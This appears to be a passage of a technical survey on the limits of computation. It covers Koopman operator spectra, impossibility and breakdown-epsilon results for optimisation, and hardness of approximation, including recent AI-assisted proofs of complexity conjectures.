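Infinite matrices also arise in the study of systems that have only a few variables. A dynamical system is a rule F that turns the present state x into the state one time step later. Often F is unknown, and scientists have only snapshots, which are pairs of a state x and its successor F(x). The Koopman operator K, which Bernard Koopman and John von Neumann introduced nearly a century ago, describes how measurements of the state change. If an observable g assigns a number such as a temperature to every state, then Kg is the value of g one step later:

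(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

The operator K is linear even if F is not, because the next value of f + g is the sum of the next values of f and g. But K acts on the infinite-dimensional space of all observables, so it amounts to an infinite matrix.

For the system F(x) = x/2, the observable g(x) = x halves at every step, so it has eigenvalue 1/2, and g(x) = x² has eigenvalue 1/4. In general, an observable with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λⁿ over n steps. It decays if |λ| is below 1, and stays constant or oscillates steadily if |λ| = 1. The spectrum therefore separates a complicated system into trends and oscillations with known time scales. If the residual is a small number ε instead of 0, the error from forecasting with λⁿ grows roughly in proportion to nε.

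The most widely used way to compute the spectrum of the Koopman operator K, extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), chooses N observables, estimates an N × N matrix from snapshots, and computes its eigenvalues. This is again a truncation, and it can fail in the same ways. For example, let F double the angle of each point on a circle. With the standard wave functions as observables, K acts like a collection of shift matrices. EDMD then finds only the eigenvalues 1, from the constant functions, and 0, although K has arbitrarily small residuals at every point of the unit circle.

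### Systems that defeat every learning method

In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) study the set of λ at which the Koopman operator K has arbitrarily small residuals. They prove that no single sequence of algorithms converges to this set for every continuous, invertible, area-preserving map of a disc, even if the algorithms can use any number of snapshots, each to any accuracy.

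The proof begins with a half-turn of the disc, which returns every point to its starting position after two steps and has spectrum {1, −1}. A second map turns circles of different radii by slightly different angles, and its spectrum is the whole unit circle. After finitely many snapshots of the second map, a successful method must output a point within distance 1 of the number i, which is about 1.41 from both 1 and −1.

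Colbrook and colleagues show that one can stretch and bend the disc, without changing any areas, so that the half-turn agrees with all of those snapshots to the requested accuracy. The distorted half-turn still has the spectrum {1, −1}, so the method's output for it is wrong. They then repeat the argument inside smaller and smaller discs around the centre, each time leaving the outer part unchanged. The final system is a distorted half-turn, but the method's outputs return near i infinitely often.

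Randomness does not help much. For every randomised method and every probability p above 50 per cent, there is a system on which the method converges with probability less than p. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that methods fail on half of all systems.

The distortions can be abrupt between the sampled points, but knowing how fast F can vary does not remove the difficulty. Colbrook and colleagues show this with smooth maps of the interval from 0 to 1 whose slopes stay within known bounds. Each map divides the interval into infinitely many pieces, which shrink towards both ends, and moves every piece onto the next. In the simplest case, the ratio of the lengths of successive pieces near 1 approaches some number α below 1, and the spectrum is the ring of complex numbers with absolute values from √α to 1/√α. For α = 0.81, these values range from 0.9 to about 1.11. Finitely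 many snapshots give no information about the pieces nearest the ends, so changing the ratio repeatedly, closer and closer to the ends, can make a method's outputs alternate between different rings.

### Which assumptions restore convergence

One limit is enough if F preserves volume, as mechanical systems without friction do, and we know a bound on how far apart F can send nearby states. The table compares the number of limits needed here with the number needed for infinite matrices.

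| What the user knows | Infinite matrix | Koopman operator |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the two facts below | 3 | 3 |
| How fast the entries decay, or how fast F can vary | 2 | 2 |
| That the matrix is self-adjoint, or that F preserves volume | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns agree because the corresponding facts have the same effect. A bound on how fast F varies determines how many snapshots are enough for a given number of observables, just as known decay determines how many rows to read. When F preserves volume, the smallest residual equals the distance from the spectrum.

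The algorithm of Colbrook and colleagues uses residuals instead of the eigenvalues of a truncated matrix. EDMD compares the next value of each observable with the present values of the chosen observables, and loses any part that the chosen observables cannot express. The new algorithm also compares the next values with one another, so the residual includes the lost part. If both facts hold, every point the algorithm outputs has a known error bound, so the problem is in Σ₁.

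No method with a single limit can decide whether a system has any eigenvalue other than 1, even when the system is smooth, invertible and volume-preserving, with known bounds on its derivatives. Two limits are enough. This affects researchers who train autoencoders, a type of neural network, to find coordinates in which a system becomes linear, because exact coordinates of this kind come from eigenvalues. Colbrook and colleagues recommend looking for observables with small residuals instead, which takes only one limit.

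### Experiments, from an oscillator to Arctic sea ice

Colbrook and colleagues compared their algorithm with EDMD on the Duffing oscillator, a standard non-linear system with two variables, with and without friction. Both methods used the same snapshots and observables. EDMD produced many false eigenvalues and did not converge as the number of observables grew, while the new algorithm converged. Colbrook and colleagues found the same contrast for two chaotic systems, an electrocardiogram and sea-surface heights. EDMD worked well only for a periodic flow past a cylinder.

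They also analysed monthly satellite measurements of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. Most of the eigenvalues that EDMD computed had large residuals, but 17 had small ones. These described the average ice cover, the yearly cycle, and a slow decline concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas, with a time scale of 233 months.

A test compared forecasts that used only patterns with small residuals against IceNet, a neural network, and SEAS5, a leading physical model. Each method predicted which places would have ice from 2012 to 2020, up to six months ahead. The new forecasts were more accurate than IceNet and SEAS5 at every lead time beyond one month. The model behind them had at most 260,100 parameters and trained on a laptop in under a second, whereas IceNet has 44 million and takes more than a day to train on a graphics processor.

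This is good evidence that residuals help to choose reliable patterns, but the one-limit theorem does not explain the success. In a volume-preserving system, every λ with arbitrarily small residuals has absolute value 1, so patterns cannot decay. We also don't know a bound on how fast the rule for sea ice can vary. The residuals come from only about 500 months of data, and they measure how steadily a pattern behaved in those data, not its distance from the true spectrum.

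### What a finite computation can learn from this

Real computations stop after finitely many steps, and laboratories collect finitely many snapshots. If a system has finitely many states, its Koopman operator is a finite matrix, and an algorithm can compute the spectrum with a known error. One might therefore dismiss the theorems as results about infinite problems that don't matter in practice.

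But the failures already occur with finite matrices. If a matrix consists of one block with a million rows and ones in its corners, a program that reads only the first 1,000 rows and columns finds the false eigenvalue 1. Reading the whole matrix would correct the mistake, but nothing in the part it read indicates that this is necessary. A single finite block is enough to make any one run fail. The impossibility proof uses an infinite matrix only because it has to rule out infinitely many algorithms.

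A two-limit result also rules out the common practice of raising all the indices together. For Koopman operators without a known bound on F, no fixed rule, such as one observable for every hundred snapshots, works for all systems. It is better to keep the observables fixed, add snapshots until the results settle, and only then add observables, although settled results may still change later.

The user can look for information that removes a limit, such as a conservation law or a bound on the decay of the matrix entries, or can solve an easier problem. For example, finding the spectrum of a general bounded matrix takes three limits, but finding the numbers z whose smallest residual is at most 0.01 takes two.

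A one-limit method can converge too slowly to be useful, because the number of limits does not measure how long a particular computation will take. Numerical results can also be right when a problem needs more limits. Serge Aubry and Gilles André used numerical work to conjecture a formula for the total length of the spectrum of the almost Mathieu operator, a model of an electron in a magnetic field. Computing such lengths takes at least two limits in general, so their calculations had no general guarantee, but Artur Avila and Raphaël Krikorian later completed a proof that the formula was right.

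## Why can an answer be computable to one accuracy and no further?

An algorithm can get the spectrum of an infinite matrix wrong because of entries it has not read. The unread digits of a single number can cause the same kind of failure, even in a linear program with two unknowns. In the example below, an algorithm can always come within about 0.71 of a correct answer, but no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 0.70. Bastounis and colleagues use the same mechanism in nearly all their impossibility proofs for optimisation.

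### A linear program with two unknowns

Suppose a kitchen can buy two foods, each at a price of 1 per kilogram. A kilogram of the first contains 1 unit of protein, and a kilogram of the second contains 1 − δ units, where δ is a small number that may be positive, negative or zero. The kitchen wants exactly 1 unit of protein at the lowest cost. If it buys x₁ kilograms of the first food and x₂ of the second, the problem is to

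minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1, with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

The protein requirement gives x₁ = 1 − (1 − δ)x₂, so the total cost is 1 + δx₂. The minimiser therefore depends on the sign of δ:

- If δ is positive, buying any of the second food raises the cost, so the only minimiser is (1, 0).
- If δ is negative, the second food is the better buy, so the only minimiser is (0, 1/(1 − δ)).
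- If δ is 0, every mixture costs 1, so every point on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a minimiser.

As δ passes through 0, the minimiser jumps from one end of this segment to the other, a distance of √2. When Bastounis and colleagues tested MATLAB's solvers on this program, the solvers returned badly wrong minimisers once δ was small enough.

Let the input class Ω contain every δ from −1/2 to 1/2. As before, the algorithm can read δ to within 2⁻ᵏ for any k but never exactly, and any minimiser is acceptable.

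### Why no algorithm can guarantee 0.70

When δ is 0 and every reading an algorithm receives is 0, the algorithm has to halt, so there is a largest k that it requests. If this k is 20, the algorithm's most accurate reading has an error of at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth.

Now let δ be either 2⁻²⁰ or −2⁻²⁰. In both cases, 0 is still a valid reading for every k up to 20, so the algorithm can receive the same readings as before, stop at the same point and give the same output. But the correct answers for these two inputs are (1, 0) and roughly (0, 0.999999), which are about 1.41 apart. No point lies within 0.70 of both, so the algorithm's error is larger than 0.70 on at least one of them.

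Reading more digits does not help, because an algorithm that stops at k = 1,000 fails in the same way for δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or δ = −2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. As the positive and negative values of δ approach 0, the distance between their answers approaches √2, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below √2/2 (about 0.7071).

The argument also holds when the readings are not misleading. Suppose a measuring device always truncates δ after k binary digits, and the programmer knows this. Every δ closer to 0 than 2⁻²⁰ still gives the reading 0 for all k up to 20. Bastounis and colleagues likewise prove their result for one fixed choice of readings, which is stronger than proving that no algorithm works for every valid choice.

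An algorithm can achieve an error of √2/2 without reading δ by always returning the midpoint (1/2, 1/2). The midpoint's distance from (1, 0) is √(1/4 + 1/4) = √2/2. If δ is negative, the minimiser is slightly closer, and if δ is 0, the midpoint is itself a minimiser. The threshold is therefore exactly √2/2.

The midpoint is a correct answer for δ = 0, and the failures occur only for nonzero δ near 0. The proof requires δ = 0 to be in the class because an algorithm must stop reading that input at some point.

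### Changing the input class

If Ω contains every δ from −1/2 to 1/2 except 0, an algorithm can reach any accuracy. It requests readings for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one is more than 2⁻ᵏ from 0. That reading has the same sign as δ, and the sign determines which food to buy. If δ is negative, the algorithm can then compute 1/(1 − δ) as accurately as necessary. The search stops by k = 11 if δ is 0.001, and by k = 101 if δ is 10⁻³⁰.

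However, no fixed number of digits is enough for the whole class. If an algorithm never went beyond k = M, it could receive only zeros for both 2⁻ᴹ and −2⁻ᴹ, and it would be wrong on one of them. To guarantee an error of at most 0.70 for both 10^(−1,000,000) and its negative, an algorithm may have to read more than three million binary digits. On the original class, the search never halts if δ is 0, so it is not an algorithm.

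The difficulty disappears if δ is guaranteed to be at least 0.001 away from 0. A single reading with k = 10 has an error of at most 0.00098, so it must have the right sign. The problem is even easier if δ is guaranteed not to be negative. The answer (1, 0) is then always correct, including at δ = 0, so the algorithm doesn't need to read anything.

### Strong and weak breakdown epsilons

The original problem is in Δ₂ but not in Δ₁. It is in Δ₂ because an algorithm can return the midpoint of the segment until a reading settles the sign of δ, and then return the correct end. But neither fact shows that an error of 0.71 is easy to guarantee.

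Bastounis and colleagues therefore define two thresholds, called breakdown epsilons. The strong breakdown epsilon is the least upper bound of all numbers ε for which every algorithm has an error greater than ε on some input in Ω. Algorithms can guarantee any error bound above this threshold on all inputs in Ω, but none below it.

The weak breakdown epsilon also accounts for how much the algorithm reads. It is the least upper bound of all ε such that, for every algorithm and every number M, there is an input on which the algorithm's error exceeds ε or it reads more than M digits. Reading takes time, so no algorithm can keep its error below this threshold on every input within a fixed time limit.

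The strong threshold can never be larger than the weak one, because an algorithm that fails without a time limit also fails with one. The example gives these values:

| Input class | Strong breakdown epsilon | Weak breakdown epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| All δ from −1/2 to 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same class without δ = 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Only δ at least 0.001 away from 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only δ from 0 to 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

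The proof works for any problem with two sequences of inputs that approach the same limit while their answers stay at least κ apart. Bastounis and colleagues show that the weak breakdown epsilon is then at least κ/2. If the common limit also belongs to the input class, the strong breakdown epsilon is at least κ/2 too. In the example, κ can be as close to √2 as one likes.

### What a coin flip can achieve

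A randomised algorithm can flip a coin and return (1, 0) for heads and its best estimate of (0, 1/(1 − δ)) for tails. For each input, its answer is then accurate with probability 1/2, except at δ = 0, where both answers are accurate. No randomised algorithm that always halts can guarantee a higher probability.

In the run with δ = 0 and readings of 0, the number of digits that the algorithm reads may now depend on the coins, but there is some k that it does not exceed in 99 per cent of cases. In those cases, it gives the same output for 2⁻ᵏ and −2⁻ᵏ, and this output can be within 0.70 of only one of the two answers. The two probabilities of success therefore add up to at most 0.99 + 2 × 0.01 = 1.01, so one of them is at most 0.505. Replacing 99 per cent with a figure closer to 100 brings this limit as close to 1/2 as we like.

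Programmers often make a randomised algorithm more reliable by running it many times and taking the most common answer. This cannot work here, because the combined procedure is also a randomised algorithm that always halts, so the same limit applies to it. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves a limit of 1/2 for computing certain neural networks as well.

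Surprisingly, an algorithm can do better if it is allowed to run for ever on some coin flips. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the best possible guarantee for their optimisation problems is then 2/3. In the example, the algorithm can choose one of three actions with equal probability:

1. Return (1, 0).
2. Return an estimate of (0, 1/(1 − δ)).
3. Search for the sign of δ, and return the correct minimiser after finding it.

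If δ is not 0, the search succeeds and one of the two fixed answers is correct. If δ is 0, the search never ends, but both fixed answers are correct. So two of the three actions succeed in either case.

No algorithm can succeed with probability greater than 2/3 on every input. Suppose an algorithm succeeds with probability at least q on every input, and let h be the probability that it halts when δ is 0. Then h is at least q, because a run must halt to succeed. The runs that halt when δ is 0 can be right for only one of two nearby inputs with opposite signs, while the other runs could be right for both. This gives 2q ≤ h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − h ≤ 2 − q, so q is at most 2/3.

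The probabilistic strong breakdown epsilon expresses such limits in terms of a probability p. It is the least upper bound of all ε for which every randomised algorithm has, on some input, a probability greater than p of making an error greater than ε. In the example, for algorithms that always halt, it equals 0.71 if p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If algorithms may run for ever, it drops from 0.71 to 0 at p = 1/3 instead. A weak version also counts a run as a failure if it reads more than M digits. If the class excludes δ = 0, the weak version still equals 0.71 for every p below 1/2, so randomisation does not remove the need for unlimited time.

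### Moving the threshold to any digit

The same barrier can occur at any decimal place, not only at an error as large as 0.71. If the kitchen needs s units of protein instead of 1, both minimisers and the threshold are multiplied by s. For s = √2 × 10⁻ᴷ, the threshold is exactly 10⁻ᴷ.

The example also works for basis pursuit, a method for finding solutions with few non-zero entries. Basis pursuit minimises |x₁| + |x₂| and allows negative values, but in this example it has the same minimisers. *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (Wind, Antun and Hansen, 2023) states the corresponding theorem that, for every K, there is a class of basis pursuit problems for which no algorithm can guarantee an error below 10⁻ᴷ, but some algorithm can guarantee any error bound above 10⁻ᴷ.

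Bastounis and colleagues count an answer as correct to K digits if its error is at most 10⁻ᴷ. They choose the numbers in their linear programs so that the two competing minimisers are (4 × 10⁻ᴷ, 0) and (0, 4 × 10⁻ᴷ), ignoring further entries, which are always 0. For K = 3, these are (0.004, 0) and (0, 0.004). The threshold is about 0.0028, so three digits are impossible because they require an error of at most 0.001.

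They then add a second group of inputs, for which the minimisers are ten times larger and the tie is missing. For K = 3, the possible answers in this group are (0.04, 0) and (0, 0.04). An algorithm can tell the two groups apart by reading the size of the requirement. On the combined class, the difficulty depends on the number of digits:

- Three digits are impossible because of the first group.
- Two digits are possible, but the running time has no upper limit. For the first group, the algorithm can return (0, 0), which has an error of only 0.004. For the second group, it has to find out which minimiser is correct, and this can take arbitrarily long.
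- One digit is easy, because (0, 0) has an error of at most 0.04 on every input.

K counts decimal places, and the digits that an algorithm gets right in this example are all zeros. Relative to the size of the answer, the unavoidable error is as large as it was before rescaling. If the kitchen must also buy exactly one kilogram of a third food, the answer as a whole has an ordinary size, and the unavoidable error is small relative to it. But the algorithm still cannot determine which of the first two foods to buy.

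### Jumps, ties and the minimum value

The minimiser jumps at δ = 0, but the lowest cost varies continuously. It is 1 if δ is at least 0, and 1/(1 − δ) if δ is negative. Changing δ by 2⁻ᵏ changes this cost by at most 2⁻ᵏ, so an algorithm can compute it to any accuracy from a single, sufficiently precise reading of δ. For example, if the reading for k = 20 is 0, the lowest cost is between 0.999999 and 1, whatever the sign of δ.

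For δ = −0.001, the midpoint costs 1, close to the minimum of about 0.999, and meets the protein requirement to within 0.0005. However, it is still 0.706 away from the minimiser.

The jump could not occur without the tie. As δ approaches 0 from above, the minimiser stays at (1, 0), and as δ approaches 0 from below, it approaches (0, 1). Both points meet the requirement for δ = 0, and because the minimum value changes continuously, both are minimisers there. A tie alone does not make the problem hard, as the class of non-negative δ shows. The problem is hard when no single answer at the tie is nearly correct for all nearby inputs.

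Accepting any minimiser makes the task easier. Suppose the kitchen prefers the first food when costs are equal, so the only correct answer for δ = 0 is (1, 0). The task then becomes impossible even for the class of δ from −1/2 to 0, because an algorithm cannot distinguish 0 from a tiny negative number. Without this preference, it could always return an estimate of (0, 1/(1 − δ)). The preference also lowers the best guarantee from 2/3 to 1/2 for randomised algorithms that may run for ever. Any run that halts with the correct answer for δ = 0 gives the wrong answer for some negative δ.

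Adding a small penalty, such as 0.001(x₁² + x₂²), to the cost removes the tie but does not help to solve the original problem. The new problem has exactly one minimiser for every δ. This minimiser moves continuously from near (0, 1) to (1, 0) as δ rises from about −0.002 to 0.002, so an algorithm can compute it to any accuracy. But for δ very close to 0, the new minimiser lies near the midpoint, about 0.71 from the minimiser of the original problem.

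### Why solving the halting problem would not help

The search for the sign of δ stops if and only if δ is not 0. An oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program stops, might therefore seem to supply what the algorithm lacks. If the oracle determined that the search stops, the algorithm could run it. Otherwise, the algorithm could return any point on the segment.

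The oracle needs a complete program, but the search depends on readings of δ that the algorithm has not yet made. After 20 readings of 0, the algorithm cannot write down the remaining ones, because δ could be 0, 2⁻²⁰ or −2⁻²⁰. The impossibility proof therefore holds with or without an oracle, as do the earlier lower bounds for general algorithms.

The oracle would help if the user supplied a program that produces the readings of δ, because the search would then be a complete program and the oracle could determine whether it stops. It is not enough for such a program to exist. Any computer can store the numbers 2⁻²⁰ and −2⁻²⁰, but the algorithm fails because it receives them inexactly. A machine that received δ exactly could compare it with 0 in one step.

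### Why bounded condition numbers do not rule out the jump

Bastounis and colleagues prove that one standard condition number is at most 15 for their linear programs, and at most 179 for all the optimisation problems in their main theorem. It is finite even though the answer can jump, because of how they define it.

The condition number is defined using the distance between the answers before and after a small change z to the input, divided by the size of z. It is the largest value this ratio approaches as z shrinks to 0, over all inputs in the class. If an input has several minimisers, the distance between the two sets of answers is the smallest distance between a point in one set and a point in the other.

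In the kitchen example, this condition number is at most 1. If δ is 0.001, the definition eventually involves only changes smaller than 0.001, which cannot alter the sign of δ, so the jump does not affect the condition number. If δ is 0, every point on the segment is a minimiser before the change. The new minimiser is on the segment or very close to it, so the smallest distance is tiny even though the other end of the segment is 1.41 away. If the definition used the largest distance instead of the smallest, the condition number would be infinite.

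Bastounis and colleagues also discuss a condition number that is infinite at the tie, δ = 0. It is the size of an input divided by its distance from the nearest input with more than one minimiser. They do not include it among the condition numbers that stay bounded in their impossibility theorem. Their claim that every algorithm can fail on well-conditioned inputs therefore holds for the measures they bound, but not for every measure of sensitivity.

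In the kitchen example, a bound on this last condition number keeps δ away from 0 and makes the problem easy. But the problem can still be easy when the condition number is infinite. The class of non-negative δ includes the tie at δ = 0, where the condition number is infinite, yet (1, 0) is correct for every input in the class. Bastounis and colleagues find that some matrices used in compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements, also have an infinite condition number of this type, even though an algorithm can find the minimisers quickly.

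## How does this differ from ordinary hardness of approximation?

In the kitchen example, guaranteeing an error of 0.71 is easy, but guaranteeing 0.70 is impossible. Computer scientists have studied similar thresholds since the early 1990s under the name hardness of approximation. Those older thresholds separate fast computations from slow ones and depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. Bastounis and colleagues prove their thresholds without that assumption, and below some of them even unlimited time does not help.

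### P, NP and approximation algorithms

The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes/no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability (SAT), whose input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. An algorithm can check one choice quickly, but 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ choices.

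In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would provide one for every problem in NP. Problems with this property are called NP-hard. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that nobody had proved P ≠ NP by 25 November 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about algebraic formulas. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have long seen VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP, but it does not settle that question.

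When the best solution takes too long to find, a good one may be enough. In MAX-3SAT, every clause contains three different variables, and the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that as many clauses as possible are true. An approximation algorithm with a ratio of 0.8 runs in polynomial time and always makes at least 80 per cent as many clauses true as the best assignment.

A ratio of 7/8 is easy to reach. A clause with three variables is false for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so a random choice makes it true with probability 7/8. An algorithm can do as well without randomness by fixing one variable at a time. For each of the variable's two values, it computes how many clauses would be true on average if the remaining variables were set at random, and it keeps the value with the higher average. This average starts at 7/8 of all clauses and never falls.

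The approximation threshold is the best ratio that polynomial-time algorithms can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Bastounis and colleagues express it as an error, so a ratio of 7/8 corresponds to an error of 1/8. For some NP-hard problems, the threshold error is 0. One is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Polynomial-time algorithms can come within any fixed percentage of the best value, however small.

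### How the PCP theorem produces a threshold

The hardness of SAT does not by itself imply that MAX-3SAT has a positive threshold error. Even if no assignment satisfies all of a million clauses, one may satisfy 999,999 of them. An approximation ratio of 0.99 is too coarse to distinguish this list from one that can be fully satisfied.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem widens the gap. It states that every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a proof that a computer can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof passes every possible check, but if the answer is "no", every attempted proof fails at least half of the checks.

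Suppose each check reads ten bits. We can treat the bits of the proof as variables and write the checks as clauses. Ten bits have 1,024 patterns, and we need one clause for each pattern that the check rejects, so a check needs at most 1,024 clauses. If the answer is "yes", some choice of bits makes every clause true. If it is "no", at least half of the checks fail for every choice, and each failed check has at least one false clause, so at least 1/2,048 of all clauses are false.

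The number of possible checks is polynomial, so an algorithm can write this list quickly. An approximation algorithm with a ratio above 2,047/2,048 could then distinguish the two cases and solve every problem in NP. The argument proves that the threshold error is positive for MAX SAT, the version that allows clauses of any length, but does not determine the error's exact value.

Johan Håstad later found the exact threshold for MAX-3SAT. Each of his checks reads only three bits of a proof and tests whether their sum has the required parity. A correct proof passes almost all of these checks, but if the answer is "no", no attempted proof passes much more than half. The requirement that x + y + z be even can be written as four clauses, each ruling out one combination with an odd sum. When a check fails, exactly one of its four clauses is false. If half of the checks fail, one eighth of all clauses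 are false, so any ratio above 7/8 is NP-hard to achieve.

Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) state in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* that Håstad's result applies even when some choice of truth values makes every clause true. In that case a fast algorithm can always make 87.5 per cent of the clauses true, but if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can always reach 88 per cent.

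### Max-Cut and the Unique Games Conjecture

For many other problems, there were some ratios that no known fast algorithm reached, but nobody could prove that reaching them was NP-hard. One was Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found the best known algorithm in the 1990s. It gives each node an arrow of length 1 and chooses the directions so that the arrows of linked nodes point as far apart as possible. This step is a problem in semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, and algorithms can solve it quickly to high accuracy. The algorithm then takes a random plane through the arrows' shared starting point and groups the nodes by which side their arrows are on.

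If the arrows of two linked nodes form an angle θ, the link adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total that the semidefinite program maximises. The plane separates the two nodes with probability θ/180°. The ratio of this probability to the link's contribution is smallest at about 134°, where it is 0.742/0.845, or about 0.878. Because the program's maximum total is at least the number of links in the best cut, the algorithm cuts on average at least 0.878 times that number.

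*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives 16/17, or about 0.941, as the ratio above which approximating Max-Cut was known to be NP-hard. This left open whether a fast algorithm could reach 0.9, for example.

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close this gap. A unique game consists of a network, a set of colours, and a rule for every link that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. The aim is to colour the nodes so that as many rules as possible are satisfied. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find, because the colour of one node determines the colours of its neighbours, and so on through the network. It is then enough to try each colour for the first node. But if even one rule has to be broken, following it can give the wrong colour to every node coloured afterwards.

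The Unique Games Conjecture states that, for any small positive ε and δ, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from games where no colouring satisfies more than a share δ. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that, if the conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, the Goemans–Williamson ratio is the exact threshold for Max-Cut. Prasad Raghavendra then proved that, if the conjecture holds, a general method based on semidefinite programming comes arbitrarily close to the threshold for every problem where, as in Max-Cut, the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

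OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that it was one of 372 results from an unreleased AI model. The proof converts any list of three-variable clauses into a unique game in polynomial time. If some assignment of truth values to the variables makes all the clauses true, the game has a colouring that satisfies nearly all its rules. Otherwise, no colouring satisfies more than a small share of them. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean that covers the full statement and includes a new formal proof of the PCP theorem.

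The same release contains a proof of the Max-Cut threshold that does not use the conjecture. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), another such proof concerns Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. A simple algorithm finds a set at most twice as large as necessary, and guaranteeing any smaller factor is NP-hard.

Thresholds that depended on the conjecture now follow from P ≠ NP alone. The table gives examples for problems where a higher ratio is better.

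| Problem | Ratio that a fast algorithm achieves | Ratios that are NP-hard | Did hardness rest on the conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 | Above 7/8 | No |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | Above 0.878 | Yes |
| MAX-2SAT | 0.940 | Above 0.940 | Yes |
| MAX SAT, clauses of any length | 0.797 | 0.8734 and above | Yes |

Brakensiek and colleagues proved the upper limit for MAX SAT in December 2026, with the help of an OpenAI model. Short clauses make a ratio of 7/8 difficult to achieve, because a random assignment satisfies a single-variable clause only half the time. The exact threshold is still unknown.

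### The extended Smale's 9th problem

Bastounis and colleagues ask Smale's question for inexact input. Is there an algorithm that decides whether an optimisation problem has a solution and, if so, computes one to K digits, in time polynomial in K and the size of the problem? Their theorem on computing minimisers covers four types of problem, each with a matrix A, a list of numbers y and an unknown x. Here ‖x‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, and ‖x‖₂ means its ordinary length.

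- Linear programming minimises ⟨c, x⟩ subject to Ax = y and x ≥ 0.
- Basis pursuit minimises ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η, where η allows for errors in the measurements y.
- Lasso minimises ‖Ax − y‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁. A larger λ favours solutions with fewer non-zero entries.
- Constrained Lasso minimises ‖Ax − y‖₂ subject to ‖x‖₁ ≤ τ.

In basis pursuit and the first form of Lasso, one can replace ‖x‖₁ with the total absolute difference between neighbouring entries of x. This version suits images made up of uniform areas with sharp edges.

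Lasso penalises large entries, but it does not remove the tie, unlike the small squared penalty in the kitchen example. Consider minimising (x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ − 1)² + 0.1(|x₁| + |x₂|). If δ is positive, x₁ contributes more to the sum for the same penalty, so the minimiser is (0.95, 0). If δ is slightly negative, the minimiser is very close to (0, 0.95). These points are about 1.34 apart, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below about 0.67 for all δ near 0.

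For each of the four types and every whole number K above 2, Bastounis and colleagues construct one input class Ω with three levels of difficulty:

- **K digits are impossible.** No algorithm computes K correct digits on every input in Ω. No randomised algorithm that always halts can guarantee them with a probability above 1/2. If randomised algorithms may run for ever, the best possible guarantee is exactly 2/3.
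- **K − 1 digits are possible, but the time is unbounded.** Some algorithm computes them on every input. But for any algorithm and any time limit, there is an input on which it exceeds the limit or gives a wrong answer. With a randomised algorithm, the probability of this can be made at least as high as any chosen number below 1/2.
- **K − 2 digits take polynomial time.** The number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in n, the number of entries in A and y. The number of digits that the algorithm requests grows even more slowly, as a polynomial in log n.

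For K = 5, an algorithm can achieve an error of 0.001 in polynomial time. An error of 0.0001 is also achievable, but with no bound on the running time, and no algorithm can achieve an error of 0.00001. The theorem holds for all the usual ways of measuring the distance between two lists of numbers. The last two cases already occur with four equations and five unknowns. Larger problems are needed only for the first case, because "polynomial time" describes how the running time grows with the size of the problem.

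These two levels also occur when all the inputs are well-conditioned by several standard measures. The condition number of AAᵀ is at most 3.2, and that of the solution map is at most 179, as in the previous section. The ratio of the size of the data to the smallest change that would make the requirements impossible to meet is at most 4. The difficulty does not come from huge numbers either, since the entries of A are at most 1 in absolute value and those of y at most 2.

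The answer to the extended problem thus depends on the number of digits. No algorithm exists for these classes if the user wants arbitrarily many digits, but a fast one exists if K − 2 digits are enough.

### Generalised hardness of approximation

In *Generalised hardness of approximation and the SCI hierarchy*, Gazdag and Hansen (2022) use "generalised hardness of approximation" to mean a sudden change in difficulty at some positive error threshold. An algorithm can compute an answer to within any error above the threshold, but below it the computation becomes intractable or impossible, in many cases whether or not P equals NP. The following table is a simple phase diagram comparing this with ordinary hardness of approximation.

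| | Large error allowed | Intermediate error | Small error required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, if P ≠ NP | Polynomial time | No separate range | Computable, but not in polynomial time |
| Generalised | Polynomial time | Computable, but with no limit on the time | Impossible |

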